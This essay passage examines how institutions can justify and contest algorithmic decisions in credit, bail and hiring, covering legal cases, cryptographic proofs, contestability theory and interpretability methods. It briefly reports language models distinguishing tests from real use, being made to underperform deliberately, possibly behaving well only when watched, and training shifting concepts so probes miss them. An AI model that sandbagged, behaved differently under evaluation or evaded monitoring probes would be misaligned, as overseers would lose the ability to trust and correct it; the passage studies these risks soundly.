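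Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which is no longer safe to assume for large language models. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, it would identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Other researchers have shown that language models can be prompted or trained to deliberately do badly on selected tests. A credit model that only adds up features can't do this, but an institution that uses a language model to assess applications would have to consider that possibility.

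### Outcomes that nobody observes

In many high-stakes decisions, nobody can measure accuracy properly because the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Robbins asks how anyone would notice that an algorithm had wrongly denied someone a loan.

Suppose a lender accepted 700 of last year's 1,000 applicants, and a new model correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid in 665 cases, or 95 per cent of those with known outcomes. The model also predicts that all 300 refused applicants would have defaulted. Its accuracy over all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 66.5 per cent, if all 300 would have repaid, to 96.5 per cent, if all 300 would have defaulted. The lender cannot tell from its records where in that range the true figure lies.

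A lender can narrow this range by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It will lose some money on them but learn how many repay. An employer could do something similar, although a bad hire may cost more than a bad loan. A court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants it considers most dangerous.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a partial solution for bail in 2017. It requires that some judges be more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers have the model choose which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 it would detain, then compare how many of the remaining 80 reoffended with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. This can show whether the model chooses better than the strict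 judge, but it provides no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed.

This is a serious problem for the demand for proof because it is worst in bail, hiring and credit, where calls for explanation are also strong. When nobody can run the kind of trial London relies on, an institution that claims to have proved its model accurate may have shown only that the model works for the kinds of people the institution used to accept.

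### Accurate predictions on forbidden grounds

A decision can also be correct and still rest on grounds the institution has no right to use. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that labels someone a dangerous criminal because of his race. He may be dangerous, but that does not justify using his race as the reason for the label.

Testing can detect some of these cases. If a model uses race directly, an auditor can change the race recorded in a file, run the model again and see whether the result changes. But a model can use features closely linked to race, such as postcode. Comparing outcomes by group may reveal the resulting disparity, as Krishnan suggests. Someone must then decide whether postcode is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, which they can do only after learning that the model relies on it.

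Robbins would therefore sort decisions by whether they need reasons. He thinks accuracy is enough for a program that examines photographs of moles, because the only consequence of a positive result is a biopsy and dermatologists also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like. A refused loan does need reasons, but he argues that an explanation is useful only if a person can check that the reasons in it are acceptable. If people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that institutions should not use machine learning for decisions that need reasons.

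Robbins's argument goes too far. It works better against opaque models than against machine learning in general. The loan card's designers might agree that late payments and debt are fair things to consider without knowing how many points each should get or whether the limit for debt should be 35 or 40 per cent of income. Machine learning can help answer those questions from past records, and it can produce a short scorecard that anyone can read, of the kind Rudin recommends. People can also often recognise a bad reason more easily than they can list every good one in advance.

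### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Advocates of testing often say that critics hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers. John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in 2019, saying that people generally accept officials' own accounts of their reasons, so algorithms should have to meet a similar standard. Durán and Jongsma use this argument to defend doctors who rely on black boxes. They add that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which many doctors could not fully explain.

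There is good evidence that people's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead offer reasons that seem plausible.

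Later psychologists have qualified this conclusion. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while doing a task than when asked to explain it afterwards. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another interpretation of the stocking experiment. A shopper might examine the pairs from left to right and switch to the next one whenever it seemed at least as good. She would tend to end up on the right even though she had chosen by quality. The reasons people give therefore seem unreliable in some conditions and fairly informative in others, which supports asking officials to record their reasons as they decide.

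Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. After a driverless car crashes, its engineers need to know what in its design caused the mistake so that they can correct every other car that runs the same software, whereas nobody can do the equivalent for human drivers.

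Similar reasons support a stricter standard in credit. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she sees, while a faulty model can affect every applicant at every branch. Konrad and colleagues point out that society licenses surgeons based on exams, supervised practice and results, without a theory of how they think. But exams work well for people partly because someone who passes can usually handle similar tasks. Konrad and colleagues' own evidence shows that this is much less true of AI, so a good test result justifies a narrower licence for an AI system than for a surgeon.

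## The case for justification, records and a real chance to overturn a decision

Even if a system has passed every test, a refused applicant may still need to show that her own refusal was wrong. Government offices faced this problem long before computers, and administrative law requires them to give reasons, keep records and let someone with authority reverse a decision. Many legal scholars want the same duties to apply to any institution that uses a model to make high-stakes decisions. They care more about whether the institution can answer for its use of the model than about whether people can see inside it.

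### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the lender adds a point to its card for applicants born abroad, then refuses a foreign-born applicant and tells her exactly how she reached 3 points. The explanation is complete and faithful, but the refusal is still discriminatory. Explaining how her score arose does not justify the refusal, which would require reasons why the lender may use that rule and apply it to her.

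The American legal scholar Danielle Citron made an early case for this approach in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. She studied programs that decided welfare claims. Programmers had to translate the law into code, and in Colorado they got hundreds of rules wrong. One mistake denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. A printout of the program's steps would have accurately described how it reached such a refusal, but not shown that the limits had no legal basis. Citron wanted agencies to test code against the law and keep a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted to require officials hearing appeals to explain in detail why they relied on the computer.

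With machine learning, nobody writes the rule. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas pointed out in 2018 that a model may use a real statistical pattern that nobody can make sense of. Describing the pattern doesn't show whether it is a fair reason to refuse someone. They therefore want institutions to document how they developed a model and why it has the rules it does. For the loan card, the lender would have to record why it set the debt limit at 40 per cent. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt draws a similar distinction. A court has to decide whether the law permits a decision, and it can't do that just by learning how software reached the decision.

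Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, base the objection to opaque systems on duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they judge. These duties cover both how decision-makers form beliefs about someone and how they act on those beliefs. The paper discusses failings such as ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. If a lender ignored proof that an applicant missed her payments while in hospital, a letter clearly explaining the decision would not make up for it.

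### Two disputes over secret scores

In *State v. Loomis* (2016; republished by California Courts, 2024), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how much secrecy a fair procedure allows. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included risk scores from COMPAS, whose developer kept the formula secret. Loomis argued that he could not check a score's accuracy without seeing how the company had calculated it.

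The court disagreed. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and he could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. But the court also barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that nobody has validated the system for Wisconsin's population.

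These rules make the judge responsible for justifying the sentence, but the secrecy of COMPAS still left basic facts in dispute. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of gender without settling who was right. A judge who reads the required warnings also learns only that a score may be wrong, not by how much or in which direction. The sentencing judge had cited the risk scores when ruling out probation, and later said the sentence would have been the same without them. The Supreme Court accepted that claim, although nobody could test it.

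Secrecy mattered more in Houston, where the school district rated many teachers with software from the company SAS between 2011 and 2015, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The software compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The district defined teachers with scores of −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. SAS would not show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores itself. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access than any teacher. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone, because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and the new results might change every other teacher's score.

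The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests they couldn't recheck because the samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled for the controllers, and the judge held that the teachers also needed a way to check their results. He did not order SAS to publish its code. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". His ruling let the teachers' claim continue but was not a final verdict. The district settled later that year, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports.

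Loomis could check the answers behind his own scores, and the court believed that the scores had hardly affected his sentence. A Houston teacher's score, by contrast, depended on data about other teachers' students, and she could lose her job because of it. But the Houston ruling also shows the limits of a right to check, since teachers could insist on a correct calculation but not on a good way of measuring teaching. According to Education Week (2017), the union had argued that the method put teachers of high-achieving students and English learners at risk of lower scores. The judge dismissed the claim that the method was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools.

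### What an institution can record about a black box

An institution can keep good records without understanding how its model works. For each application, a lender can log the data it held that day, the version of the model, the score, and the name and reasons of any officer who changed the result. It can also document why it chose its threshold and what its tests found. A reviewer can then run the same data through the same version of the model. If the lender retrains its model every month and deletes the old versions, nobody can reproduce a refusal from last year.

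Publishing a program's source code achieves less than people often expect. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that in machine learning the code may reveal only the method of learning and not the rule the model learned. Even publishing the rule doesn't show people whether the institution followed it in their case. Independent audits can help, but the weakest kind only lets auditors submit inputs and observe outputs. Researchers who tested online advertising this way found that changing a user's gender changed which job advertisements appeared, but they could not find out why. Auditors can learn much more if they have the code and logs, and if the designers planned for inspection from the start.

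### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll and colleagues also propose a way for an institution to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. A lender could do this in four steps:

1. Before it takes applications, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a short piece of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the model from it, and the lender cannot swap in a different model later.
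2. For each applicant, it publishes commitments to her data and to its decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces the committed decision from the committed data. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the model or the applicant.
4. If she challenges the refusal, a court can order the lender to reveal the model and data, and can check that they match the commitments.

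The lender can use the same technique to prove particular facts about its model, such as that an applicant's score would not change if her file listed a different gender. When a decision involves chance, as in a visa lottery, the agency running the draw can commit to the source of the random numbers in advance, so that nobody can rerun it until a favoured person wins.

In Houston, SAS could have kept its code secret while proving that it had scored every teacher with the same program. The proof would not have revealed errors in the students' test records or a programming mistake that affected everyone, and it would not have shown that test results are a good measure of teaching. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an institution can apply a bad policy consistently. A lender that gave every foreign-born applicant an extra point could prove that it had applied this rule to all of them.

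The main practical obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* found related methods efficient enough for secret proceedings across the whole US federal judiciary, but machine learning involves far more calculation. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute produced proofs that a company had trained a logistic regression model correctly, and said they still had to reduce the computation required and extend the method to more complex models.

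Proving a single decision is easier, because the proof does not have to cover the training. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. A typical credit model is far smaller, so a lender should be able to afford such proofs, at least for disputed decisions. Proving that a company trained a very large model correctly is much harder, and even that proof would not show that the training data was accurate or that the company had a right to use it.

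### Which errors justify a reversal

An applicant with access to good records still needs to know what would count as proof that the lender should change its decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to answer this using the institution's own standards. They accept that people may also contest those standards, for example as discriminatory, but leave that aside.

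Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot see the future, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold, τ. This gives three decisions to compare, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- the ideal decision, d\* = y, where y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not
- the decision her features warrant, d(x), which is 1 if p(x) > τ, where x is her true data and p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with that data
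- the actual decision, d̂(x̃), which is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the lender's model

Freiesleben and colleagues use these to define four levels of error. The table lists the levels from the strongest grounds for a reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid, or accepted someone who would not | Facts the model did not consider |
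| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from the one her true features warrant | Wrong input data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her file or a very similar one | A counterfactual or local rule that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her file or a very similar one | A feature attribution that points in the wrong direction |

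A decision can turn out to be wrong even though the person's features justified it. For instance, a lender may reasonably refuse someone who then wins the lottery and could have repaid easily.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help. This proves that the model makes a mistake somewhere near his case, but it doesn't prove that the refusal itself was wrong, though he might think so.

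A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose x is each applicant's true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the lender refuses her. A counterfactual shows that someone with x = 0.26 would get 0.52 and be approved. Two such similar people should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But both are below 0.5, so the lender was right to refuse the first applicant and would be wrong to approve the second.

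Feature attributions provide even weaker evidence. Around x = 0.6, this model's estimate falls as the true chance of repayment rises, and an attribution method such as LIME would reveal that the estimate moves in the wrong direction. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for "anchors", which are conditions that almost guarantee a particular decision for similar files. If we judge by common sense that enough of the people who meet those conditions deserve the opposite decision, the model is wrong about some of them, but not necessarily about the applicant.

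These results assume that common sense is right, but sometimes it isn't. For example, a lender may have a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

The argument is convincing, but only about whether the outcome was correct. Asking to borrow too little is not an acceptable reason for a lender to refuse someone, even if the applicant would have defaulted. On the view that institutions must justify their decisions, the lender would have to make a new decision, though not necessarily approve the loan.

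### When equally good models disagree

When the equally good models in a Rashomon set disagree about a person, Freiesleben and colleagues treat the disagreement as evidence of error. Their version of the set contains models from the same development process that differ only in choices such as settings or random starting points. They prove that, for a given applicant:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

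Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, then draws 100 equally good models at random and finds that 38 would approve her and 62 would refuse her. Her features warrant only one of these decisions, so 62 of the models are wrong if it is approval and 38 are wrong if it is refusal. Nobody knows which it is, but at least 38 per cent of the models are wrong either way, so the estimated lower bound is 0.38. With only 100 models, the true bound could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

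The result assumes that the data on file is correct, that the lender drew its model from the same process, and that it has no good reason to think its model is better than the others. The lender could challenge any of these assumptions, for example by showing that its model did better on more recent applicants.

It could also point out that most of the models support the refusal. The bound would still be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and 38 refused her, although she would have a much stronger case. The bound measures how often this way of building models gets her case wrong. It doesn't show which decision is right or give the probability that this particular refusal is wrong.

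The reason for the disagreement also matters. If every model puts her chance of repaying within a point or two of the threshold, she is a borderline case, which any threshold will produce. If some models estimate 20 per cent and others 90 per cent, the lender knows very little about her. Even 100 models that agree can all be wrong if they were trained on the same flawed data. A bound of 0.38 therefore seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to approve the loan automatically.

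Freiesleben and colleagues propose that institutions tell each person how much the models disagree about their case. The institution would have to draw the models at random without looking at the person's file, so that it could not pick ones that support its decision.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

An applicant has a simpler case when the input data is wrong. If she can prove that the credit bureau recorded a late payment by mistake, and the model would approve her with the correct data, the lender should reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the model itself makes the right decisions. The lender could reject that assumption only by admitting that its model is unreliable. To use this argument, applicants need to see their data and test what the model would do with corrected values.

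A decision may also be wrong because the model's inputs left out an important fact. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might be able to show early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the institution knows the true probabilities.

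Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, 40 of them would repay, and the lender approves only those with more than a 50 per cent chance of repaying. It refuses all 100 and makes 40 mistakes. It then learns that 20 of the applicants missed payments because they were in hospital, and that 17 of these 20 would repay. If it approves those 20 and refuses the other 80, it wrongly approves 3 and wrongly refuses 23, for a total of 26 mistakes.

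However, the theorem as stated holds only for a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose the lender requires a 70 per cent chance of repayment, and 75 of 100 applicants with identical files would repay. It approves them all and makes 25 mistakes. A new fact then divides them into two groups of 50, of whom 45 and 30 would repay. The lender now approves the first group and refuses the second, making 35 mistakes (5 bad loans and 30 missed good ones). This can still be the better policy, because a lender with a 70 per cent threshold treats a bad loan as more costly than a missed good one, and the new fact lowers the total cost of its mistakes.

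The lender will rarely have figures like these for a new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters. Because she is likely to mention only facts that help her, a reviewer should ask for supporting documents and consider what she may have left out.

### Cost, gaming and appeals that exist only on paper

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models, letting people query them and reading new evidence could be a burden, but reply that an institution that cannot support a real challenge perhaps should not automate the decision. That is reasonable for bail or welfare, but harsh for a small loan. A lender can train 100 small credit models cheaply, but few institutions could train 100 large neural networks. The others could still correct data and hear new evidence, which don't require extra models.

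Openness can also help people cheat. Kroll and colleagues note that tax authorities, for example, cannot publish exactly how they choose whom to audit. Cryptographic commitments let them keep the rule secret and still prove they followed it. Letting people query a model is riskier, because someone with unlimited queries could learn which false statements would get them approved. Freiesleben and colleagues would allow only a limited number of relevant queries. A lender could also require proof of any corrected data before changing its decision.

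The most serious worry is that appeals may achieve nothing. Houston's teachers had a right to a hearing, with a representative and the chance to question witnesses. The district argued that the hearing officer could disregard the score. The judge found it hard to believe that any officer would feel free to do so when the district used the score to define which teachers were ineffective. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI and found that most wanted the same appeal processes as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. But a reviewer who sees only the score, or has no power to overrule it, can do little more than repeat the decision. Institutions could make ineffective appeals easier to spot by publishing the appeal records that the Verification Coverage standard would require.

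People also cannot appeal against a system they don't know about. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and that gaps in regulation will leave some of the people AI harms without redress. Institutions therefore need to tell people when they use a model, and auditors need to examine decisions that nobody has challenged.

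## The case for understanding a neural network's internal workings, and how far that has got

Good records let a lender reproduce a black box's decision a year later, but they do not show how the black box reached it. Researchers in technical interpretability try to find this out, and some argue that society should not rely on the most powerful AI systems until people can inspect what happens inside them. Dario Amodei, then head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for this in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

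### Systems that nobody designed in detail

Programmers write each instruction in ordinary software, so somebody can usually say why a program does what it does. A neural network's developers choose its general design, data and training method, but training then sets billions of numbers automatically. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, as saying that such systems are grown more than built. Anthropic's interpretability team writes in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

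Amodei thinks many of the dangers of AI follow from this ignorance. Developers cannot predict which harmful behaviours will emerge from training, and can discover the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards only by trying them. They also cannot rule out deception by watching a model, since a deceptive one might behave well whenever anyone was watching. He compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He expects AI to become central to the economy and national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how it works.

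This is a serious reply to the advocates of testing. Aspirin works the same way inside a trial as outside one, but a language model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when it is being tested. The reply applies much less to ordinary credit models, which can't tell the difference. Many of the black-box models lenders use are also not neural networks.

American law requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing a mortgage, but a lender does not have to look inside its model if it can establish those reasons another way. Amodei's further claim, that opacity legally prevents the use of AI for mortgage decisions because lenders must explain them, is therefore only partly right.

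The knowledge Amodei wants also differs from what a refused applicant needs. He hopes for something like an MRI scan, which would show developers a model's tendencies to deceive, its weaknesses and its dangerous knowledge, so that they could repair it before anyone relied on it. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against her and whether the lender was entitled to use them. A scan of the network would not tell her that a late payment on her file was recorded by mistake, and a counterfactual explanation can help her without anyone understanding the network's internal workings.

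### Reading one concept from the network's activity

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it changes in dozens of successive layers. These numbers are the network's internal activity. The simplest way to read it is a probe, a small model that researchers train to detect one concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activity at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. The probe uses logistic regression, the method FICO uses for credit scores, but its inputs are internal activity instead of late payments.

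Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank CVs, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's internal activity contains information about which applicants have children. She collects several hundred CVs, half of which mention children, and records the model's activity as it processes each one. She then fits the probe's weights and constant to predict which CVs mention children. Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the weights are 2, −1 and 0, the constant is −1, and the activity for a new CV is 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5. The logistic function converts this total to a probability of about 82 per cent that the CV mentions children.

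This would show that the information is present, but not that the ranking depends on it. To find out, the auditor has to intervene. She can remove the part of the activity that the probe detects, let the model finish its calculation, and see whether the ranking changes. If parents move up the list, the model was probably using the information against them. Researchers have used such interventions to reduce racial and gender bias in hiring decisions by language models.

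A probe can detect only what somebody thought to look for, and it stops being reliable if developers use it to train the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that if training penalises a model whenever a probe detects a concept that still helps the model score well, training may shift the concept to a different pattern of activity. The probe then detects nothing, although the model still uses the concept. An auditor therefore has reason to keep her probes away from the people who train the model.

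### Splitting the activity into parts

To find concepts that nobody has listed in advance, researchers first need to know which parts of the network to examine. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the obvious choice, the neuron (a single unit of the network), was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

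A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. Researchers call each one a feature. To avoid confusion with inputs such as income, it helps to call them internal features. The autoencoder first converts the activity x into a much longer list, f, which gives the strength of each internal feature. It then uses f to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original activity:

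f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights (Wₑ and W_d) and constants (bₑ and b_d) to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the internal features. It pushes most of them to zero, so only a few are active at once. λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized, as it does in CORELS, the program that searches for short rule lists.

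Suppose the activity consists of the two numbers 3 and 4, and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could use one internal feature for each number, with strengths of 3 and 4. The reconstruction would be perfect, and the penalty would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. It could instead use a single feature that stands for the combination (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5. The reconstruction would again be perfect, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4, but the penalty would be only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which makes the single feature the better solution under the formula.

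It also tends to make the autoencoder slightly understate how strongly internal features are active. If the strength falls from 5 to 4.95, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495, lowering the total to 0.4975. Researchers have since developed versions that limit or count the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

After early work on tiny models, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million internal features, including one for hesitation and one for music that expresses discontent. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

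The labels are also guesses, made by a person or another AI system that looks at the texts that activate an internal feature most strongly and suggests what they have in common. The usual summary scores are not enough to confirm that the result is meaningful, since autoencoders can get similar scores on trained networks and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Tracing one medical answer

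A list of internal features does not explain an answer until somebody knows how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. They train a replacement model, in which about 30 million internal features take over the work of the original's neurons.
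2. They run a prompt through it and add correction terms wherever its activity differs from the original's. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the replacement has missed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the answer. The direct contribution is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second.
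4. They delete the minor contributions and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main routes from the prompt to the answer.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

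The attribution graph contained features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other symptoms. These activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not contain the word. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine, which were the model's two most likely answers. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were active at the same time.

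The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model, and its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. They would expect this result from the graph, so it is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features helped cause the original answer, and stronger evidence than a plausible written explanation would be.

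However, this was a textbook case with an obvious diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues also traced an answer about a 45-year-old man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which would be a good way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The features for a blocked artery were active, but the graph did not make clear why, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. A doctor who had to justify the question to a patient would learn little from this graph.

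### What the tracing missed

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the rate were the same for loan refusals, a lender that refused 1,000 people could give a partial account of only about 250 decisions. The lender would also need specialists. When the method works, someone with practice can usually see the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing it takes longer.

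Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper from Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that the best replacement for an 18-layer model, without correction terms, chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. A replacement that matched a lender's model on only half its decisions would be useless for explaining them. The correction terms make the replacement match the original on a given prompt, but they add parts that nobody can interpret.

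The graphs also left out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, known as attention. The method copied the original model's attention patterns and treated them as fixed. For the pregnant patient, a graph could show that information about her blood pressure reached the answer, but not why the model retrieved it. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to add this. According to Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability tools, other groups have rebuilt the tracing method for openly available models, so researchers outside Anthropic can now test it.

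Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method for safety audits. They think it could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

### When simpler tools worked better

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The detectors had to work on kinds of requests absent from their training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 fit them but did clearly worse than the probes on the new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap.

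The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. The finding suggests that a regulator who already knows what to look for should ask for a probe. It is less informative about whether autoencoders can reveal things nobody knew to look for, which is what researchers built them to do.

The team also gave up its larger ambition of reverse-engineering networks. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether their methods helped. Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they now test their ideas on today's models, using tasks with measurable results.

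### Training networks to have few connections

The methods above all try to make sense of a network that has already been trained. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an alternative closer to Rudin's approach, because it builds the constraint in from the start. They trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the most extreme case), so each neuron could affect only a few others.

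One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers removed every part of the network that the task did not need and could then describe what was left. Two neurons process the opening mark, one detecting that it is a quotation mark and the other whether it is single or double. An attention step later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation, where the model produces the matching mark. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task) were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that performed equally well.

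A person can follow this circuit in full, which no one can do for the computation behind the pre-eclampsia answer. But matching a quotation mark is a far simpler task than assessing a borrower. These networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections. Leading language models have many thousands of times more. The work shows that a language model can be interpretable, but only when it is too small for any institution to want to use.

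### A second look at single neurons

Sparse autoencoders seemed necessary because single neurons looked impossible to interpret. Several groups argued in 2026 that this view of neurons was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation could be described about as compactly with neurons as with an autoencoder's features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects.

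In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in an open model called Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7 per cent more have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

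Cammarata thinks that many neurons only seem to respond to unrelated things because their jobs expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job.

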